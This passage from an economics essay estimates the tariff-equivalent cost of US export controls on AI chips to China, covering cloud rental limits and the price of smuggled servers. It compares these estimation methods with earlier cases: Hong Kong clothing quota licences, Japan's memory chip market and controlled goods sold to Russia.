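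For such companies, the denial wedge on training was close to zero as long as data centres charged them the same rent as other customers. But renting has drawbacks that don't appear in the price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that customers share the capacity and depend on the operator's schedule. According to Carnegie, Chinese companies probably also rent inside the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily there than abroad. A company that would pay 10 percent more to avoid these problems faces a wedge of about 10 percent even at the normal rent.

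Rent is also a better reference for the cost of smuggled hardware than the US server price. If a server bought for 3 million dollars runs continuously for three years, each of its eight chips costs about 14.30 dollars an hour before electricity and staff, compared with the rent of 7.19 dollars in late November. A company that has to switch from renting to smuggled servers therefore pays about twice as much for computing. This wedge of 98 percent is smaller than the 445 percent based on the US server price because rents, unlike the official server price, reflect the worldwide shortage of chips. If the server stays useful for only two years, the wedge rises to almost 200 percent.

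The rule of 19 November restricts this option through its limit of 12 million points of processing performance per data centre. At 54,000 points per chip, the limit allows about 220 B300s, or 28 servers, while ByteDance's arrangement involves 36,000 chips. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that are linked to share work count together towards the limit, which also applies if an operator bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

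A limit of this kind restricts training much more than inference. A company could legally rent 200 B300s in each of 50 unconnected data centres and serve users from all of them, but it couldn't train one large model on the 10,000 chips together. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis expects a similar split, with Chinese laboratories training at home and running inference overseas. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance could move that work abroad and free some of its chips in China for training.

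Private restrictions have gone further than the rule. Nvidia's earlier 51 percent requirement applied only to new contracts and still allowed some Chinese customers. After 19 November, sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). If the sellers hold to this, new capacity is closed to Chinese inference as well, whatever the legal threshold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business after the rule, enough to rent about 200,000 B300s for a year at the November rate.

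Feenstra's formula gives a rough estimate of how much losing rented capacity would raise the price of computing. King estimates that even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60 percent to China's total. If it adds exactly 60 percent, rented chips provide 37.5 percent of the computing that Chinese companies use. If they also account for 37.5 percent of spending, losing them all would raise the price of computing by 12 percent with k at 5, 26 percent with k at 3 and 60 percent with k at 2.

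Those figures are probably too low for training. A rented B300 and a smuggled one are the same chip, so companies that lose their rented chips will want smuggled ones above all, and few are available. Downing reported in early November that the permitted alternatives, rented capacity and the Nvidia cards still legal in China, were also running short. The full effect may not come until the grace period for existing services ends in February 2027. Until then, a company with an existing contract may still be training at the old rent while a new customer can't get the same chips.

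## How the methods performed on earlier trade restrictions

The estimates for AI chips rely on grey-market quotes, broad customs codes and elasticities borrowed from other goods. Economists have had better data on some earlier trade restrictions. Hong Kong's clothing exporters openly traded the right to ship to the United States, memory chips in the 1980s were nearly identical across manufacturers, and since 2022 customs agencies have recorded what Russian buyers paid for controlled machinery.

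### Clothing quotas with a market price

From 1974 to 2004 the United States and other rich countries limited imports of clothing and textiles from developing countries, product by product and country by country. The exporting governments issued the licences, and a Hong Kong firm needed one for every shipment under a quota. Hong Kong allocated licences mostly according to past exports, but it also let holders transfer some of them, and the price of a transfer showed what the right to export was worth. *Hong Kong's Textiles Quota Allocation System*, a paper on the Hong Kong Legislative Council's website, describes the aim as moving quotas from traders who could no longer use them to those who could.

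Andriamananjara, Dean and Spinanger (2004), in *Trading Apparel*, turned such prices into export-tax equivalents with a simple formula:

export-tax equivalent = licence price ÷ (export price − licence price)

The export price includes the price of the licence, so subtracting the licence price leaves roughly the cost of making the garment. If a shirt leaves Hong Kong at 12 dollars and the licence costs 2 dollars, the tariff equivalent is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. Unlike the price-gap formula, this formula needs no reference price from another country, so freight and local taxes don't distort it.

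For 2002, average rates on clothing ranged from 0.7 percent for Taiwan to around 20 percent for China and Bangladesh. The rate for a single exporter could also change quickly. *Rent Sharing in the Multifibre Arrangement* (Krishna, Erzan and Tan, 1991) cites two earlier studies of Hong Kong. Morkre valued the licences at 23 percent of US clothing imports from Hong Kong in 1980, or about 30 percent of the price excluding the licences. Hamilton calculated a tariff equivalent of 9 percent for 1981 and 37 percent for 1982.

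Even the price of an openly traded licence doesn't measure the barrier perfectly. Krishna and Tan (1992), in *License Price Paths*, point out that a licence valid for a whole year is worth more early in the year because its holder can wait for a better price. Using the licence could also secure next year's allocation. Hong Kong reduced a firm's quota if the firm used less than 95 percent of it, so a holder without orders might have paid someone else to use the licence. The price of a one-year transfer would then be negative, although the right to export in later years was still valuable.

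Krishna and colleagues found a bigger problem. They concluded that American buyers kept 15 to 50 percent of the scarcity rent, which the licence price does not include. If American buyers had competed fully for Hong Kong clothes, the Hong Kong price, including the licence, tariff and transport, should have equalled the US price of similar clothes. In data on ten types of clothing from 1981 to 1988, it was generally lower. Where the US price was a dollar higher, the Hong Kong price was only 53 cents higher. Allowing for lasting differences in quality raised this to 85 cents, and the statistical evidence for the remaining shortfall was weak. In the shirt example, the 2-dollar licence would be only part of a total gap of 2.35 to 4 dollars, and the barrier would be 24 to 40 percent instead of 20.

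### Checking the clothing estimates

Francois and Woerz (2006), in *Rags in the High-Rent District*, estimated the effect of the same quotas using a gravity model instead of licence prices. They took an elasticity from rich countries that had no clothing quotas, then calculated the tax that would explain each exporter's shortfall in sales. For Chinese clothing sold to the United States in 2002, they estimated a tax of 67 percent, more than three times the rate derived from licence prices.

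The choice of elasticity could explain most of this difference. Francois and Woerz used 2.09 for clothing. At that value, a 67 percent tax means China sold about a third of what it would have sold without the quotas. With an elasticity of 5, the same shortfall implies a 24 percent tax, close to the 20 percent from licence prices. The trade data were therefore compatible with the licence prices, but nobody could have known from those data alone which elasticity to use. Francois and Woerz also note that licence prices leave out the rent that importers kept.

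The two methods give conflicting results on whether some other exporters faced a serious barrier. For Indian textiles in 2002, licence prices gave a tariff equivalent of 18 percent, while the gravity model gave 1.8 percent. Bangladesh had one of the highest licence-based rates for clothing, but Francois and Woerz list no barrier to its clothing exports to the United States. Firms have little reason to pay for licences unless a quota restricts them, so the gravity model probably missed a real barrier here. Its estimates also included the effects of obstacles other than quotas. The estimated rate for Vietnamese clothing peaked at 630 percent because the United States charged Vietnam unusually high tariffs, which the trade database recorded as normal ones.

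The abolition of the US quotas on 1 January 2005 allowed a further check. If a quota is equivalent to a 20 percent export tax and production costs don't change, abolishing it should lower the export price by 17 percent. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2009) found that prices of quota-constrained goods from China fell by 38 percent that year, while prices of unconstrained goods changed little. *Quantity Restrictions and Price Adjustment of Chinese Textile Exports to the US* (Bernhofen, Upward and Wang, 2011) used Chinese customs records and found that prices of constrained goods fell by 25 to 30 percent relative to other textile products. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) reports that average prices fell by 41 percent for products with binding quotas and by 31 percent for those without.

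The next table shows the export tax whose removal would have caused each of these price falls. Some studies cover only clothing, and others also include textiles.

| Evidence on US quotas against China | Year | Export-tax equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence prices, clothing (Andriamananjara and colleagues) | 2002 | About 20% |
| Gravity model, clothing (Francois and Woerz) | 2002 | 67% |
| Gravity model, clothing (Francois and Woerz) | 2004 | 113% |
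| Price fall of 38% (Harrigan and Barrows) | 2005 | 61% |
| Relative price fall of 25 to 30% (Bernhofen and colleagues) | 2005–2006 | 33% to 42% |
| Price falls of 41% and 31% compared (Brambilla and colleagues) | 2005 | 17% |

Changes in what China exported explain part of this range. Harrigan and Barrows also found that the quality of Chinese goods fell substantially after the quotas ended. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, less than a third of the price fall came from firms charging less for products they already sold, and the largest part came from cheaper firms entering the market. The price of fairly uniform products, whose quality can't change much, fell by 17 percent. That is equivalent to a 21 percent tax, almost the same as the licence-based rate, although the confidence interval runs from 2 to 43 percent.

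Licence prices were the most credible evidence because exporters could legally trade the right to ship a known quantity, separately from the goods. AI chip licences have no such market, and a grey-market quote for a B300 server doesn't separate the scarcity rent from the rest of the price. For the H200, even a tradable US licence would be worth little as long as Beijing admits fewer chips than Washington approves, because its holder might be unable to deliver. That low price would correctly reflect how little the US limit was adding to Beijing's, which no current data source can measure.

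### Japan's market for memory chips

Around 1980, American companies made about 88 percent of the 16K memory chips sold in the United States and 72 percent of those sold in third countries, but only 13 percent of those sold in Japan. Formal tariffs or quotas didn't explain the difference. American companies complained that Japan's large electronics firms, which both made and used chips, bought from one another. The average price from 1978 to 1983 was $1.47 in both the United States and Japan, so the price-gap method would have shown no barrier.

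Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, inferred the trade barrier from a model. When a factory starts making a new chip, most of its output doesn't work, and the share of working chips rises with experience. They took the speed of this learning from a US government study that implied an 18 percent fall in average cost each time cumulative output doubled. They also assumed companies broke even over the life of the chip. Learning makes an additional chip cheaper to produce than the average one, so an American company with an average cost of about $1.46 had a marginal cost of $1.05.

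An extra chip sold in Japan would have earned an American company about $1.41 after allowing for its effect on the price, or $1.34 after transport costs. The company would have gained almost 30 cents by selling it. Baldwin and Krugman's model can explain why American companies didn't sell more only if it includes a hidden cost, which they calculated as equivalent to a 26 percent tariff.

This figure depends heavily on learning by doing. In the paper's equations, the barrier falls to about 16 percent if doubling output lowers costs by 13 percent, and rises to about 30 percent if the reduction is 19 percent. Without learning, marginal cost would equal average cost. Extra sales in Japan would then have brought no profit, and low American sales would not have been evidence of a barrier.

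Baldwin and Krugman doubted their learning estimate because companies might have improved with time rather than with the number of chips they made. With learning this fast, so many companies could survive in the model only if they competed much less fiercely than economists usually assume. The model also assumed that American companies behaved in Japan as they did at home, but this matters less because they sold so little there that each extra chip hardly lowered the price of the rest. If they had been as cautious in Japan as Japanese companies were in America in the model, the estimated barrier would still be about 21 percent.

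The tariff equivalent was also a poor guide to the barrier's effects. When Baldwin and Krugman removed the barrier in a simulation, the price in Japan fell by only 7 percent, but no Japanese company entered the market. Without protected sales at home, the Japanese companies couldn't gain enough experience to compete. If US export controls gave Huawei more production experience and lowered its costs in the same way, the denial wedge would shrink over time, and a tariff equivalent for a single year wouldn't show that change.

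The calculation was plausible for memory chips because buyers could freely substitute one company's chips for another's and the same companies competed in more open markets. AI chips don't meet the first condition, since a company that leaves Nvidia has to adapt its software. The break-even assumption also fails because Nvidia's prices are about four times its production costs. The same reasoning would therefore give a barrier of at least 300 percent for any chip Nvidia could sell in China at its normal price but doesn't. That figure would measure the profit Nvidia loses on each forgone sale, not the extra cost to Chinese companies. It would also include the effect of Beijing's restrictions, just as Baldwin and Krugman's 26 percent included government policy and the buying habits of Japanese firms.

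### Controlled goods sold to Russia

Western countries restricted exports of many industrial goods to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russian companies bought more from China. Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) studied the prices these companies paid for machinery and mechanical appliances. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reports that they found prices of controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods shipped to other countries.

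The comparison removes price increases that affected all of China's customers, leaving a rise of about 72 percent (1.87 ÷ 1.09). The controls and Russia's wartime demand could both have contributed to this rise. Turkish exporters' prices for sanctioned goods sold to Russia also rose, by 25 to 55 percent relative to their other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. RBC-Ukraine reports that the median price of Russia's controlled imports rose 75 percent overall, while prices of other goods remained stable.

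Estimates for ball bearings vary widely with the method. Fortune (2025) reports that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent from 2021 to 2024, while the quantity fell by 13 percent. The average price therefore doubled. At an elasticity of 5, the gravity formula would convert the change in quantity into a tax of 3 percent and the change in value into a subsidy of 11 percent. The price increase is equivalent to a tax of 102 percent.

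The estimates for AI chips also differ by about this much. The estimates for bearings probably differ because the war and the loss of Western suppliers would have greatly increased Russian demand for Chinese bearings without the controls. The shortage may therefore have been much larger than the 13 percent fall from the 2021 level. Using the price avoids having to estimate how many bearings Russia would otherwise have bought, although the boom in demand also raised the price.

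Average prices can mislead if Russia started buying better bearings, or if customs officials count items differently. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tests for the counting problem in its own estimates of price premiums on the goods that matter most for Russian weapons. It compares only prices in the same unit. Its main estimate uses records that give a number of items, which cover about 76 percent of the trade by value. Including records that give a weight instead raises the coverage to 98 or 99 percent and gives largely the same results. Counting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the premiums, but a change in quality still could.

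These studies are possible because much of the trade is open. Chinese exporters have little reason to hide sales that their government tolerates, so customs records contain the value and quantity of completed sales. Bearings have their own customs codes, and Chinese companies sell the same kinds of goods to other countries in the same year. The records therefore provide both the price in the restricted market and the reference price.

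Nearly all of this is missing for smuggled AI chips, because their exporters hide the sales, the customs codes are too broad, and the US reference price comes from a market with a shortage.

The Russian data also have gaps. In April 2026 KSE Institute noted that figures were missing for the United Arab Emirates, an important source of controlled goods for Russia, and that several other countries had reported only part of their trade. Export prices also exclude any markup middlemen add after the goods leave China. Many of the Chinese goods probably replaced Western ones, so the 72 percent figure partly measures how much the price of substitutes rose. The price of a smuggled Western bearing may have risen more. For AI chips, the closest equivalent would be the price of Huawei's Ascend chips rather than that of a smuggled B300 server.

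Licensed H200s come closest to meeting the conditions that the Russian studies relied on. Sellers have no need to hide them, and the 25 percent US duty puts them under a customs heading that covers few other products. If the government published the number of chips under that heading as well as their value, researchers could compare the price of H200s bound for China with the price American customers pay. They could make this comparison only for chips that the government allows companies to sell to China.
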